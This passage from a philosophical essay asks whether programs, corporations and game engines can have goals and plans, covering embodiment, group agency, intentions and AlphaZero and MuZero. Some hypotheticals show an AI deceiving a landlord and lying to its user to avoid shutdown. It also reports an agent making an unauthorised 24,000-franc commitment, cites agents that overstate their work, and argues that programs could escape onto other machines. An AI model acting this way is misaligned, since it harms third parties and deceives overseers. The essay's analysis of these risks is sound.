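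The connection between this failure and hunger is unclear. Recognising a tilted figure is a visual skill, and the test cannot show whether a model fails because it lacks an internal state or because it has had too little practice with tilted figures. Kadambi and colleagues themselves expect more training and better designs to fix such failures. They propose other tests that would bear on their thesis, but have not run them. In one, a model would have to keep its simulated energy and temperature stable by resting or looking for food, even when this interfered with its assigned task.

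They also give the example of a dinner guest who asks "Where is the salt?" The listener understands that the guest wants the salt, locates it and plans how to reach for it. A body clearly helps with the reaching, but recognizing the question as a request takes knowledge of how people talk at dinner, which a language model can get from text.

The group also argues that internal embodiment would make AI safer. Kadambi says in a USC news article (McNulty 2026, *Why AI needs a "body" to truly understand the world*) that today's systems have "no built-in costs or disincentives", while living things have to weigh risks to themselves and to others. This argument has some experimental support. Kadambi and colleagues cite work on simulated learning agents that helped one another only when the experimenters linked their internal states, so that one agent's need affected the other. Internal states alone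 were therefore not enough to make the agents help. An agent with its own needs and no such link might look after only itself, and it would have a new reason to resist being switched off. The group also says that engineers need not copy human biology, so even if it is right about internal states, software could have them.

### Something at stake

Other proposals from 2026 require an agent to have something to lose. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) contrasts a language model that can describe shutdown as bad with a system that regulates its own battery level or sensor damage because its continued operation depends on them. This theoretical proposal would let a robot qualify without being alive. However, *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) warns that physical interaction alone may not create an objective that comes from within.

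In *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent*, Solms, Grimbly and colleagues (2026) describe an agent of this general kind that they built in a simulated environment. It must meet all three of its needs to stay "alive". They argue that such needs can't be added up into one score, because an animal in a burning building that only tried to reduce its total distress might escape the flames and then suffocate. Their agent has to judge which need is most pressing, given what its surroundings offer, and revise that judgement as it acts. They say it has "endogenous goals" and "skin in the game", phrases they take from the neuroscientist Anil Seth, and that language models have neither, because a wrong answer has no consequences for a model's survival.

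But researchers chose those needs and wrote them into the program, and they say the result is in many ways not so different from an agent that learns a computer game. This makes it a useful test of Jaeger's distinction. If needs that programmers wrote can count as the agent's own, then having one's own goals does not require a living body. If they can't, it is unclear why needs that came from natural selection should count as the bacterium's. The bacterium does physically fall apart when its needs go unmet, while the simulated agent "dies" only because of a rule in the program. But this difference concerns what happens after failure, and a planner can predict both outcomes equally well.

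*Artificial Id* (2026) reports an experiment in which a drive arose although nobody gave the controller a task-specific objective. This counts against the idea that every goal in an artificial system must come from an instruction. The paper attributes agency only to the lasting process made up of a population and its bodies, not to the controller that occupies one body for a time.

*Synthetic Linguistic Agency* (Chen and Chen, 2026) reports the most informative experiment on what stakes contribute. It simulates an agent that starts with 350 points of health, can only lose them, and dies at zero. In each encounter, a partner asks the agent a question, either politely or in a businesslike way. The agent can answer and appeal for protection, answer and propose an exchange, refuse but still appeal, or refuse in silence. It loses more health by answering than by appealing alone. The partner then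 decides whether to shield the agent from that round's damage. Some agents met partners who tended to reward an appeal after a polite question and an exchange after a businesslike one, while others met partners with the opposite habits. Over 60 encounters, each group learned what worked on its own partners.

Chen and Chen then took 400 of these experienced agents and continued each one's life in three ways. In the first, damage kept accumulating. In the second, the researchers restored the agent's health after every round. In the third, the agent suffered no damage and worked for an external score. In all three, giving the right kind of answer instead of the wrong kind raised the chance of protection by about 30 percentage points. The agents without lasting damage could still tell which reply suited which question, but a good reply no longer affected their health in the next round.

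That last result follows from the design, since the researchers had reset the health themselves. Chen and Chen use it to argue that vulnerability makes its own contribution to a speaker's life, and in their simulation it does. The other result matters more for a theory of strategy. The agents chose words by predicting a partner's response, and they kept doing so effectively when they had nothing to lose. But every copy had learned its habits while mortal, so the experiment doesn't show that an agent without stakes would have learned them equally well from the start. The partners also followed scripts, and Chen and Chen tested only one configuration. They say that their agent is not autopoietic.

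### Own goals and given goals

The word "agency" tends to merge having goals of one's own with pursuing goals that someone else supplied, and all this suggests separating the two. The computer scientist Joyce Chai and the philosopher Peter Railton describe the second ability in *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026). The passenger in a driverless taxi names a destination, and the car works out the route. In an emergency, the car has to brake or swerve with no time to consult anyone. Chai and Railton write that people still set most of the goals of AI systems, which have freedom mainly in choosing sub-goals and carrying out plans. They don't think agency has to be like this, because humans and other animals also form and change their final goals. But they are willing to call a robot vacuum cleaner a very limited kind of agent, along with the larva of a sponge, which can swim towards light and find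 a place to settle on a reef.

Someone who says that the taxi "wants" to reach the station usually means only that it keeps finding ways to get there. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability, uses the word in this behavioural sense, without claiming that an AI system fears failure or enjoys success. *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from AI, argues that this kind of wanting comes with the ability to complete long tasks. That is plausible, because a system that gave up or drifted off course at the first obstacle would complete few of them. A system can want things in this sense, and complete long tasks, even if the goal is not its own.

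A program can also do harm while pursuing a goal that someone else gave it. Suppose the baker tells the program to win the lease without specifying how. The program predicts that the landlord will drop the other applicant if that person looks unreliable. It writes to the landlord under the name of a supplier who doesn't exist, complaining of unpaid bills, then waits two days before repeating the baker's offer. The other applicant loses the shop. The program has planned a sequence of actions and predicted how the landlord would respond. Jaeger could say that it only mimicked an agent, but that wouldn't reduce the harm to the other applicant.

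A goal assigned by someone else can produce something like an instinct for survival, although, as Jaeger observes, machines have no intrinsic drive to preserve themselves. Suppose the baker plans to switch the program off on Friday, and the program predicts that the lease will then fall through. To stay on and secure the lease, the program might tell the baker that the landlord has promised an answer over the weekend. This requires a model of the situation that includes its own shutdown, but no fear of death. Carlsmith's argument about power relies on the same kind of reasoning. Unlike the bacterium's motive to survive, which never disappears, the program's motive would disappear once the lease was signed.

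Having its own goals would make a difference to a program if circumstances changed and nobody updated its instructions. If the baker took a job abroad and forgot to update the program, it might keep bidding for a shop that no one wanted. An animal that gets no benefit from its efforts will eventually stop. The baker could get some of the same protection by instructing the program to check every week whether the shop was still needed.

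### Jaeger's predictions in late 2026

Jaeger's claims about what algorithms cannot do have held up unevenly, and his claim about ambiguity has held up worst. He wrote that there are "no double-entendres" in a purely formal system, yet programs now pass for human in conversation, where people hint, joke and leave things out. Jaeger could reply that human writers had already worked out what matters, and that training turned their large world into a small one. That may well be how the models handle ambiguity, but he would then be conceding that they can handle it. Their ability is still patchy, since 20 models overlooked the survivor's interest in a goat. Chai and Railton also describe the models' reasoning about hypothetical situations as relatively shallow.

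Jaeger's claim that algorithms never face the problem of relevance looks wrong even for formal subjects. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that, as Williams reports, Alpöge found with Claude does not directly contradict him, because he had already granted that algorithms can produce long proofs. But the rules of proof give almost no guidance on which of countless possible steps are worth trying, and no computer could try them all. Choosing among them is a problem of relevance inside a small world. Jaeger has a stronger case about choosing the question. On the podcast Brain Inspired, he discusses the ability to judge which problems are worth solving as a basic difference between organisms and AI. In this case, a human had posed the question more than 160 years earlier.

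Jaeger's prediction that no language model will ever set its own goals is harder to assess. It is still a fair description of most systems in use. However, *From Text to Life* (2024) surveys work on "autotelic" systems, which learn to generate, select and pursue their own goals, driven by curiosity or surprise. Jaeger can answer that somebody programmed the curiosity, but he could say this of any program, whatever it did, so no observation could count against him. The prediction then follows from how he defines a goal of one's own, and it gives no guidance about what programs will do.

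He also expected algorithms to go on relying on people to mediate their effects on the world. This is true in that people built the interfaces, but false in practice, because AI systems can now act without a person carrying out their decisions. Chai and Railton note that they already drive vehicles, make financial trades and regulate dangerous industrial processes.

Jaeger inferred that an unaligned general intelligence "running free" outside its computing environment was extremely unlikely, because programs lack intrinsic goals and don't make their own hardware. Neither premise supports this. A goal that someone supplied can give a program a reason to leave, if leaving helps with the task. The separation of software from hardware, which Jaeger counts against programs as agents, makes leaving easier. A bacterium cannot move to another body, but a program can run on someone else's computer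 if it gains access, without having to build one. How likely that is depends on what the program can do and how well people guard their machines, not on the biology of the cell.

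## The corporation: when is it right to say that a bodiless thing has plans?

A shipping company can order a vessel that will not sail for five years, borrow against the cargo it expects to carry, and sue the shipyard if the vessel is late. Most people would say that the company plans to expand, though it has no body apart from those of its staff. If plans required a living body, as Jaeger's denial that programs are agents might suggest, that description would be either mistaken or figurative.

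"Microsoft intends to increase profits" might be literally true of the company, or it might be shorthand for a statement about its managers and shareholders. The philosopher Christian List argues in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that such statements are literally true of some groups. He says social scientists cannot make sense of what firms and states do without treating them as agents. If our best theories need a property to explain something, we have a provisional reason to believe the property is real, as we do with gravity. Economists model the firm as a rational maximiser of profit, and List suspects that rational maximisation describes firms better than it describes any human being. He doesn't extend the argument to every group. Treating the pedestrians on a street as a single agent explains nothing, and when workers go on strike, the agents are still the individual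 workers.

Convenience to economists is weak support for saying that a corporation has plans, since a longer explanation that mentions only people might work just as well. In their 2011 book *Group Agency*, List and the philosopher Philip Pettit gave a further argument, based on how groups arrive at their views. They count a group as an agent if it has states that represent how things are and how it would like things to be, and can act on the second in light of the first. But it is hard to say what a group's view is when its members disagree.

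### Three directors and a lease

Suppose the baker's landlord sells the building to a company with three directors. The directors agree that the company should grant the lease only if the baker can pay the rent for five years (P) and the council will approve the flue for the oven (Q).

| | P: the baker can pay | Q: the council will approve | P and Q: grant the lease |
|---|---|---|---|
| First director | Yes | Yes | Yes |
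| Second director | Yes | No | No |
| Third director | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's views are inconsistent even though each director's are consistent. If the company adopts the majority view on every question, it will believe that the baker can pay and that the council will approve, but deny that both are true. It could not explain its refusal to the baker without contradicting itself.

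List and Pettit proved in 2002 that this problem extends beyond majority voting. If a rule accepts every consistent combination of views from the members, gives each member equal weight, and treats every proposition the same way, some combinations will leave the group with inconsistent or incomplete views. To avoid this, a group has to give up one of those conditions, for example by letting its votes on some questions settle the others.

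If the directors voted only on P and Q and derived the decision from the results, the company would grant the lease, although two of its three directors think it should not. If they voted only on the lease, the company would refuse it without an agreed reason. The two procedures can also give the reverse results. Pettit's *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003) describes three judges who must order a retrial if the first trial used inadmissible evidence or if the appellant was forced to confess. One judge accepts only the first ground, another accepts only the second, and the third accepts neither. Two of the three therefore favour a retrial, but each ground fails by two votes to one, so voting on the grounds would deny it.

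A third condition widens the gap between the company and its directors. Let R be the claim that the building is structurally sound, and suppose that each director doubts a different one of P, Q and R. Every condition passes by two votes to one, so if the company decides by voting on each condition, it will grant a lease that all three directors would refuse. List mentions that in extreme cases no member shares the group's view.

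Some critics think the example proves less than it seems to. The second director, who expects the council to refuse the flue, can block the lease by also voting against P, whatever he thinks of the baker's finances. Anyone who looked only at the company's official views would misunderstand the vote. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency*, which reports an empirical test of the dilemma, concludes that the dilemma concerns how institutions are designed and reveals no break between groups' attitudes and their members' attitudes.

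The critics are right that the example doesn't establish a group mind, since a spreadsheet could apply the same voting rule. But it does show that nobody can work out the company's view from the directors' opinions about the lease without also knowing the procedure. A baker who wants to predict whether the company will sign would do better to read its rules and minutes than to poll the directors.

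### From prediction to agency

Dennett uses this sort of prediction as a test. He calls a thing an intentional system if we can predict its behaviour "usefully and voluminously" by taking the intentional stance, which means assuming that it has beliefs and goals. We can predict a volcano better by taking a physical stance and applying laws of nature. The baker can predict, without knowing anything about the directors' brains, that the property company will turn down £2,600 if it wants the highest rent and believes that somebody else will pay £2,800.

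List keeps the test but interprets a pass differently. Dennett holds that being predictable in this way is what makes something an agent, while List treats it only as evidence of agency, much as a driving licence is evidence that its holder can drive. This matters because evidence can mislead, as it would with the program that merely copies its emails from an old negotiation.

List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, proposes three conditions:

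- Intentional agency. The system can act in a goal-directed way on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- Alternative possibilities. It has different courses of action to choose from.
- Causal control. Its beliefs and goals are what make the difference to its actions.

These are conditions for free will, which is more than a system needs to have a plan, and List says his definition is deliberately undemanding. The second condition seems to exclude computers, because the state of a deterministic program fixes what it does next. List replies that what is possible depends on the level of description. A complete account of every logic gate may leave only one next step, while an account of the system's beliefs and goals leaves several open. He thinks the same is true of people and their neurons. He counts the third condition as met if the action would not have happened without the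 belief or goal, and would still have happened with it in slightly different circumstances.

List sees no reason to credit a thermostat with choice, though it can seem to meet all three. We could say that it "believes" the room is too cold, "wants" 20 degrees and "chooses" to turn on the heating, but a mechanical description explains the thermostat just as well and is simpler.

The property company does much better, especially on causal control. Suppose the board decides to rent out the shop and a clerk signs the lease. The clerk would not have signed without the board's decision, and if the clerk had been ill, a colleague would have signed instead. The company's decision therefore explains the signature better than any of the clerk's own thoughts. The company also has beliefs, recorded in its accounts and surveys, and its board chooses among real options.

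The baker's program is a harder case. It may have a note that the new owners prefer long leases, and it may choose between offering five years and three. If changing the note changes the offer, but rewording the instructions without changing their meaning does not, then the program's belief is probably controlling what it does. Language models don't always behave this way. List acknowledges that they may give inconsistent answers to different prompts, which counts against their having stable beliefs. But he cites the philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, who argue that accurate beliefs might help a model predict text, and that whether it has any is largely an empirical question.

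List groups a simple chess computer with the thermostat because we can describe it as a mechanism that maps each position to the next. Yet such a computer compares the results of possible moves, whether or not anyone finds it helpful to describe it that way. He also says we are justified in talking of choice when a system is too complex for any other explanation to be practical, which makes the verdict depend partly on how good we are at explaining things. His conditions are a reasonable guide to when we need to speak of choices, but whether a program is planning depends on what it computes.

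### Intentions as commitments

Having a plan takes more than wanting something and choosing it. In 1987 the philosopher Michael Bratman argued that intentions are a separate kind of state from desires. Someone can want to catch the 8 p.m. train and also want to hear a concert across town at 8 p.m., but cannot rationally intend to do both, as Yao notes in explaining Bratman's theory in *Acting with AI* (2026). An intention rules out conflicting options and raises further questions, such as how to get to the station. *Proactive AI* (2026) explains that a partial commitment also spares the planner from having to decide everything afresh at every moment.

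Such a commitment has to last, but it also has to be open to revision. The computer scientists Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque later formalized which changes in belief permit an agent to drop a goal. Companies build both requirements into their procedures. A budget passed in January limits what a manager can buy in June, and the board can revise it if sales collapse.

Suppose the baker's program decides on Monday to wait for the damp survey before making an offer, and on Wednesday the landlord invites bids. If the program has formed an intention, it will probably ask the surveyor to hurry rather than reconsider whether to wait, and it will still be waiting after the baker restarts the computer. If the surveyor cancels, it will stop waiting. A program that reconsiders everything whenever an email arrives has no settled intention, and one that keeps waiting for a cancelled survey is only following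 a rule. The best evidence would come from finding where the program stores the decision, changing what is stored there, and seeing whether its later emails change to match.

Researchers have begun to build tests along these lines. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes one by Chiappetta and Mahari, drawn from American case law and philosophy. The test rates a system separately on purpose, foresight, volition, coherence and "temporal commitment", meaning whether it keeps its goals over time. *Empty Commitments* (2026) mentions two more, PM-Bench and TriggerBench, which test whether an agent later acts on an intention. It also cites studies in which agents agreed to instructions and then broke them, or claimed to have finished more work than they had. An agent's statement that it will do something is therefore poor evidence that it intends to.

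Other researchers look inside the model. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B navigate to a goal, one square at a time, on a grid written as text. When it needed a key to open a door on the way, it succeeded in all 100 runs. When the researchers removed the door, which made the key useless, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three-quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. The researchers then trained separate programs, called probes, to read the model's internal activity, and recovered a rough map of the grid and plans several moves long.

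This is evidence of something like a plan in software, but not yet of a commitment. The longer plans showed up more clearly before the model reasoned in writing, and afterwards its activity centred on the next move. A probe also shows only that the information is present, not that the model is committed to following it. The useless key had an influence that a settled plan to reach the goal should have prevented.

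Yao argues that current AI systems create a "functional illusion" of shared planning but lack commitments in Bratman's full sense, which involves regulating one's own conduct by reasons. One of Yao's cases, reported by the *New York Times* in March 2026, shows how the illusion can fail. A user asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed that he would pay 24,000 Swiss francs for a corporate sponsorship. The agent kept to its goal but did not treat the limits of his request as ruling out any options. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) makes the related point that being able to perform more actions does not in itself make a system more of an agent.

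### The eye of the observer

The philosopher John Searle would have objected that no amount of such evidence is enough. He distinguished the intentionality a thing has in itself from "as-if" intentionality, which people attribute to it only because they find it useful to talk that way. A gardener may call a dry lawn thirsty, and may even predict correctly which lawn will turn brown first, but the lawn doesn't want anything. For Searle, a program's goals are like the lawn's thirst. A recent overview, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), allows that a model's words might refer to things in the world, but finds no strong evidence that the model has genuine intentionality.

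Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, reach a related conclusion without relying on any inner quality that machines lack. They ask what a mouse in a maze is after. It might be this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and all three goals predict the same turns. If the maze contains no cheese, wandering at random serves the goal as well as any other behaviour. A second mouse adds more ambiguity, because a mouse that moves away from the cheese may have a poor sense of smell or may be bluffing. They conclude that a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a formal model fits a system. Similarly, the goal of the baker's program might be to win the lease, to win it for less than £3,000, or to receive a message from the baker saying "well done".

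List responds to the charge of mere "as if" talk by arguing that a low-level description does not make a high-level one false. A person is also a system of cells and electrical signals, and we still explain votes by what voters want. This refutes the argument that a program cannot have goals because it is only an algorithm. It leaves open which goals a program has and how to distinguish a system that has goals from one that only appears to.

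Causal tests do better here because they depend on what a system would do if the world worked differently. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would not adapt if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets a price to maximise profit would change it if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

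Their main example is a mouse on the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes where it intends with probability 0.75 and slides the opposite way with probability 0.25. If it chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and if it chooses left, 0.30. Suppose the experimenter changes the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1 and gives the mouse enough trials to learn this. The two chances swap, and a mouse that wants cheese will start to go left. The same happens if the experimenter instead changes the ice so that the mouse usually slides the wrong way. If the experimenter changes both, the mouse should go right as before, whereas a mouse that only had a habit of turning towards the cheese would go left.

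Kenton and colleagues also offer a test for separating a goal from a means. The experimenter breaks the connection between the two and sees whether the system still responds to changes in the means. This partly answers Rajcic and Søgaard. If the baker's program learns that the baker will say "well done" whatever happens, and it keeps bargaining for the lease, praise was not its goal. Some pairs of goals may still be impossible to separate, but they will also be harder to tell apart in practice.

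A thermostat fails the test because it would go on switching the heater on in the cold even if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. The designers would have built it differently if they had known, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. They say the same about programs trained by reinforcement learning, because the training process adapts but the finished program, whose settings no longer change, generally does not. A language model's settings are also usually fixed after training, but it can take in new information as text. If the baker tells the program that the new owners reject anyone who haggles, and it stops haggling, it has adapted in the way the definition requires. A tester would need to vary the consequences while keeping the wording similar, to be sure that the program was responding to the facts and not to the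 tone.

The test also depends on the observer. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as a decision or a goal depends on which variables the modeller includes. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), led by Kenton's co-author Matt MacDermott, adds that the method can find an agent in one version of a causal model and none in an essentially identical version, and that it is theoretical and hard to apply in practice. Still, this dependence is milder than the kind Searle meant. The speed of a train also depends on what we measure it against, but once we have chosen, our opinions don't affect the result. The thirsty lawn fails the causal test whoever runs it, because it would turn brown in the same way even if brown grass no longer brought out the sprinkler. Searle could accept all this and still deny that a company or a program has anything in mind, but the baker would have the same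 reasons as before for wanting to know its goals.

### Acting through people

Another objection to corporate plans is that a company does nothing unless some embodied person does it. List agrees that what a group does depends on what its members do, but denies that this makes the group's actions the members' own. He uses Pettit's example of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, yet the courts held no individual responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm. In List's view, members are responsible for a company's action to the extent that they knowingly carried it out, authorised it or designed the organisation that produced it. He would assign any remaining responsibility to the company.

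This is a persuasive argument that a plan can belong to something with no body of its own. It doesn't show that there would be any plans if nobody had a body, because every belief the company acts on has passed through people with eyes and hands. The company's directors even have direct experience of things like chairs, which Madeleine learned about by talking to people who sat on them.

Human actions make up a company's actions, but they only cause an AI system's actions, through people designing the system and starting it. List describes group agents as a special case of artificial intelligence that runs on social instead of electronic hardware. If that is right, removing the people changes the hardware but doesn't in itself affect whether the system is an agent.

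### Which part of an AI system is the agent?

The law gives a company a name and a register of directors, but nothing comparable marks the boundary of the baker's program. The thing that plans to win the lease might be the trained network, the copy of it now running, the character it adopts in its emails, or the whole system with its instructions, notes and email account.

The network is an unlikely candidate because it may be serving thousands of other customers at the same time, possibly including the rival applicant, and it can hardly want both applicants to get the shop. A single running copy is a better candidate, but it may last only as long as it takes to write one email. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* argues that when the instructions supply an objective, the training and the input are enough to explain the behaviour, so there is no need to suppose that the model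 has an objective of its own. According to the paper, no known experiment on deceptive behaviour shows otherwise.

The third possibility, the character, comes from Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds, who argued in 2023 that a chatbot is best understood as playing a role. They illustrated this with the game of twenty questions, in which an honest player thinks of an object at the start. A language model may say that it has done so, but if the user regenerates its final answer several times, it can name a different object each time, all consistent with its earlier replies, because it never settled on one. In their account, the model maintains a range of possible characters and narrows it as the conversation goes on.

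So if the baker's program writes that it has a maximum price in mind but does not record the figure, there may be no figure. One copy continuing the conversation could stop at £2,850 and another at £2,950. Once the figure is in the program's notes, every later copy that reads them can keep to it. Newer models often reason in writing before they reply, and they can settle such details there, but the details last only as long as the system keeps the text.

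The whole AI system is therefore the best candidate for having long-range plans. List similarly holds that free will would belong to the whole AI system and not to the computer, just as it belongs to a person and not to the person's brain. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, hold that an agent's actions must always reflect what it has learned and done over time, as well as its abilities and surroundings. They judged that the language models of that time did not qualify, and suggested adding lasting memory and tools.

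A simple experiment supports this choice. If we delete the notes, the plan to wait for the survey is gone, even though the network is unchanged. If we keep the notes and replace the network with a newer one, the plan will probably continue, much as a company's plan survives a change of directors. But the notes don't explain everything. If training has given the network a habit of exaggerating, the programs of both applicants will exaggerate, and a fault in the network is the better explanation. Kenton and colleagues describe the same situation in a learning program made of two parts, one that acts and one that advises it. They find two agents when they model the parts in detail and one when they model them together, and they accept both descriptions as accurate.

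### A company with no members

An AI system might one day control a company as well as resemble one. The American law professor Shawn Bayern argued in 2014 that existing law may let software control a company that has no people in it. His method uses a limited liability company, whose owners are called members and whose internal contract, the operating agreement, sets most of its rules. One person founds the company as its only member, with an operating agreement that requires it to do whatever a certain program decides, and then withdraws. If the company still exists after the withdrawal, it can own property, sign leases and sue, all on the decisions of a program that the law does not recognise as a person.

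The obvious obstacle is that companies are supposed to have members, and a uniform act adopted by a number of American states dissolves a company after 90 consecutive days without any. Bayern replies that the operating agreement can override this default. He has also suggested that two companies could each become the sole member of the other. Critics, including the lawyer Matthew Scherer, respond that legislators wrote these rules for companies with people behind them, and that courts should not read them as permitting companies without people. It is also unclear who would enforce the operating agreement once it had no human parties. Bayern's reading fits the wording of the act better, but judges often consider a rule's purpose too.

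Lawmakers have mostly addressed related questions. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 ruled out legal personhood for AI, but in Bayern's scheme the legal person is the company. Since 2021 Wyoming has allowed one kind of company to be managed by software on a blockchain, though managing a company is different from being all that remains of it. California has concentrated on liability, and Yao describes two of its recent laws. AB 316 prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending themselves simply by saying it acted autonomously. SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. Neither law settles how to divide the blame among a user, a developer and the design of the system.

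None of these rules depends on whether the software really has plans. Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, proposes that an AI system must have agency, an understanding of other minds and self-awareness to be a person in the philosophical sense, and finds the evidence about current systems inconclusive. A company needs none of the three to be a legal person. A shell company that has done nothing for years can own a building, but the baker's program cannot sign a lease in its own name, however good its plans are. If the program did control a memberless company and the company stopped paying rent, the landlord could sue the company for whatever was in its bank account. To recover the rest, he would have to look for a person who had built the program or set it to work, and in California that person could not use the software's autonomy as a defense.

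## Game-playing programs: planning and imagination inside software

Researchers can study how a game-playing program plans by inspecting its calculations one by one and changing them to see what happens. This makes games the best-documented case of planning by software without a body.

### A sacrifice in numbers

Suppose a chess player has two possible moves and counts material using the usual values: 1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen. One move takes a pawn and leads to no further captures. The other offers the opponent a knight. If the opponent takes it, the player can capture the queen. Otherwise, the player can capture a rook.

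| First move | Opponent's reply | Balance after the reply | Player's second move | Balance after that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the pawn | Quiet move | +1 | Quiet move | +1 |
| Offer the knight | Takes the knight | −3 | Takes the queen | +6 |
| Offer the knight | Leaves the knight | 0 | Takes a rook | +5 |

A player who looks no further than the opponent's reply expects to lose the knight for nothing, and so takes the pawn. Looking one move further shows that offering the knight is worth at least 5. An opponent who looks that far will not take the knight, because losing a rook is better than giving up a queen for a knight. Choosing well here takes planning, because the player has to compare sequences of moves, and strategy, because the result depends on what the opponent will do.

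*Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) notes that researchers in AI and cognitive science have long modelled planning as a search through a tree of this kind. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) puts the number of possible positions at about 10<sup>47</sup> for chess and 10<sup>71</sup> for shogi, or Japanese chess. No computer can examine them all, so a program has to choose which moves to explore further.

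### How AlphaZero searches

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that started with the rules of chess, shogi and Go but no human games or advice. Its neural network takes a position and returns a probability for each move, which serves as a first guess at which moves are worth trying, and an estimate of the final result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.

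Before each move, AlphaZero runs 800 simulations. A simulation starts from the present position and follows moves for both sides through the tree until it reaches a position that is not yet there. It adds that position, gets the network's estimate of it, and averages the estimate into the record of every move on the path. At each position *s* along the way, the program follows the move *a* with the highest score. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, give the rule, which in slightly condensed form is:

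score(a) = Q(s,a) + C × P(s,a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

- Q(s,a) is the average value that earlier simulations found after playing *a* from *s*.
- P(s,a) is the probability that the network gave to *a* before any search.
- N(s,a) is the number of simulations that have already tried *a* from *s*.
- N(s) is the number of simulations that have tried any move from *s*.
- C sets the weight of the second term. It equals 1.25 + ln((N(s) + 19,653) / 19,652), which rises from 1.25 to only about 1.29 over 800 simulations.

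The first term favours moves that have done well so far. The second favours moves that the network rated as promising but the search has explored little, and it shrinks each time the program tries the move.

In the knight example, suppose 90 of 100 simulations have tried the pawn capture and 10 have tried the knight offer. On a scale from 0 to 1, the capture has an average value of 0.60, and the offer has 0.50 because few simulations have reached the rook yet. The network gave the capture a probability of 0.8 and the offer 0.2. The capture then scores 0.60 + 1.255 × 0.8 × 10/91 = 0.71, and the offer scores 0.50 + 1.255 × 0.2 × 10/11 = 0.73. The next simulation therefore follows the offer, although its average is lower. If that simulation finds the rook, the offer's average rises and more simulations follow it. In match play, the program makes the move it has tried most often.

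AlphaZero trains by playing against itself. After each game, the training procedure adjusts the network so that its move probabilities get closer to the search's choices and its predictions of the outcome get closer to the actual result. The search usually plays better than the network alone, so the network can improve by copying it, and a better network then improves the search.

In 100 games against Stockfish, then a champion chess program, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish. Silver and colleagues call this selective search "arguably a more 'human-like' approach". Dreyfus complained that computers have no sense of what matters before they start to calculate. AlphaZero gets that sense from the move probabilities P(s,a), which it learned without a body, although only for the three games it practised.

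The AlphaZero-style selection rule has been hard to beat. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) used language models to invent and test alternative search methods. The best of these, paired with trained networks on 17 games, reached a rating of 508.9, against 508.1 for the AlphaZero-style rule, a difference within the margin of error.

### MuZero learns the rules

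AlphaZero's search relies on a perfect simulator, since the rules tell it exactly what follows from each move. Nobody has such a rulebook for landlords. MuZero, the program that Schrittwieser and colleagues presented, learns a model of its own to use instead. The model consists of three functions:

- The representation function turns what the program has observed, such as a Go board or recent frames of a video game, into a set of numbers called the hidden state.
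- The dynamics function takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state.
- The prediction function takes a hidden state and estimates its value and which moves are good.

To look three moves ahead, MuZero encodes the board once and then applies the dynamics function three times, without using the real board in between. During training, it replays stretches of its own games, predicts five steps ahead, and adjusts all three functions together so that the predicted rewards, values and moves come closer to the recorded ones.

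A hidden state only has to support good predictions, so it need not look like a board or even contain enough information to redraw one. The search also doesn't check whether imagined moves are legal. MuZero learns not to consider illegal ones because they never occur in the games it trains on.

Even so, MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go. It also beat the best previous program, which had no world model, in 42 of 57 Atari video games. In Go, the learned model remained reliable in searches much longer than those used in training. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained the Go network with searches of about a tenth of a second, then let it search for up to ten seconds, and it did as well as a program with the true rules. On Atari, longer searches helped much less, and the gains levelled off at around 100 simulations, perhaps because the model was less accurate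 for those games.

MuZero still played Atari games well when it chose moves using its neural network alone, with practically no search. Its designers suggest that the network had absorbed the benefits of searching. It might have learned thousands of rules of thumb, or it might have learned to plan internally.

### Plans without a search program

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, studied this possibility with Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a warehouse onto marked squares. The player cannot pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and one careless early move can make the puzzle unsolvable. Their network learned only from reward. It had a memory and processed its internal state several times before each move, but had no search program or separate world model.

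After a billion steps of training, the program solved 99% of levels it had not seen before. It had trained on levels with four boxes, but its success rate fell by only 3.5% on levels with seven. When researchers gave it extra time to compute before its first move, it solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels, which would not happen if it only had a fixed set of reactions.

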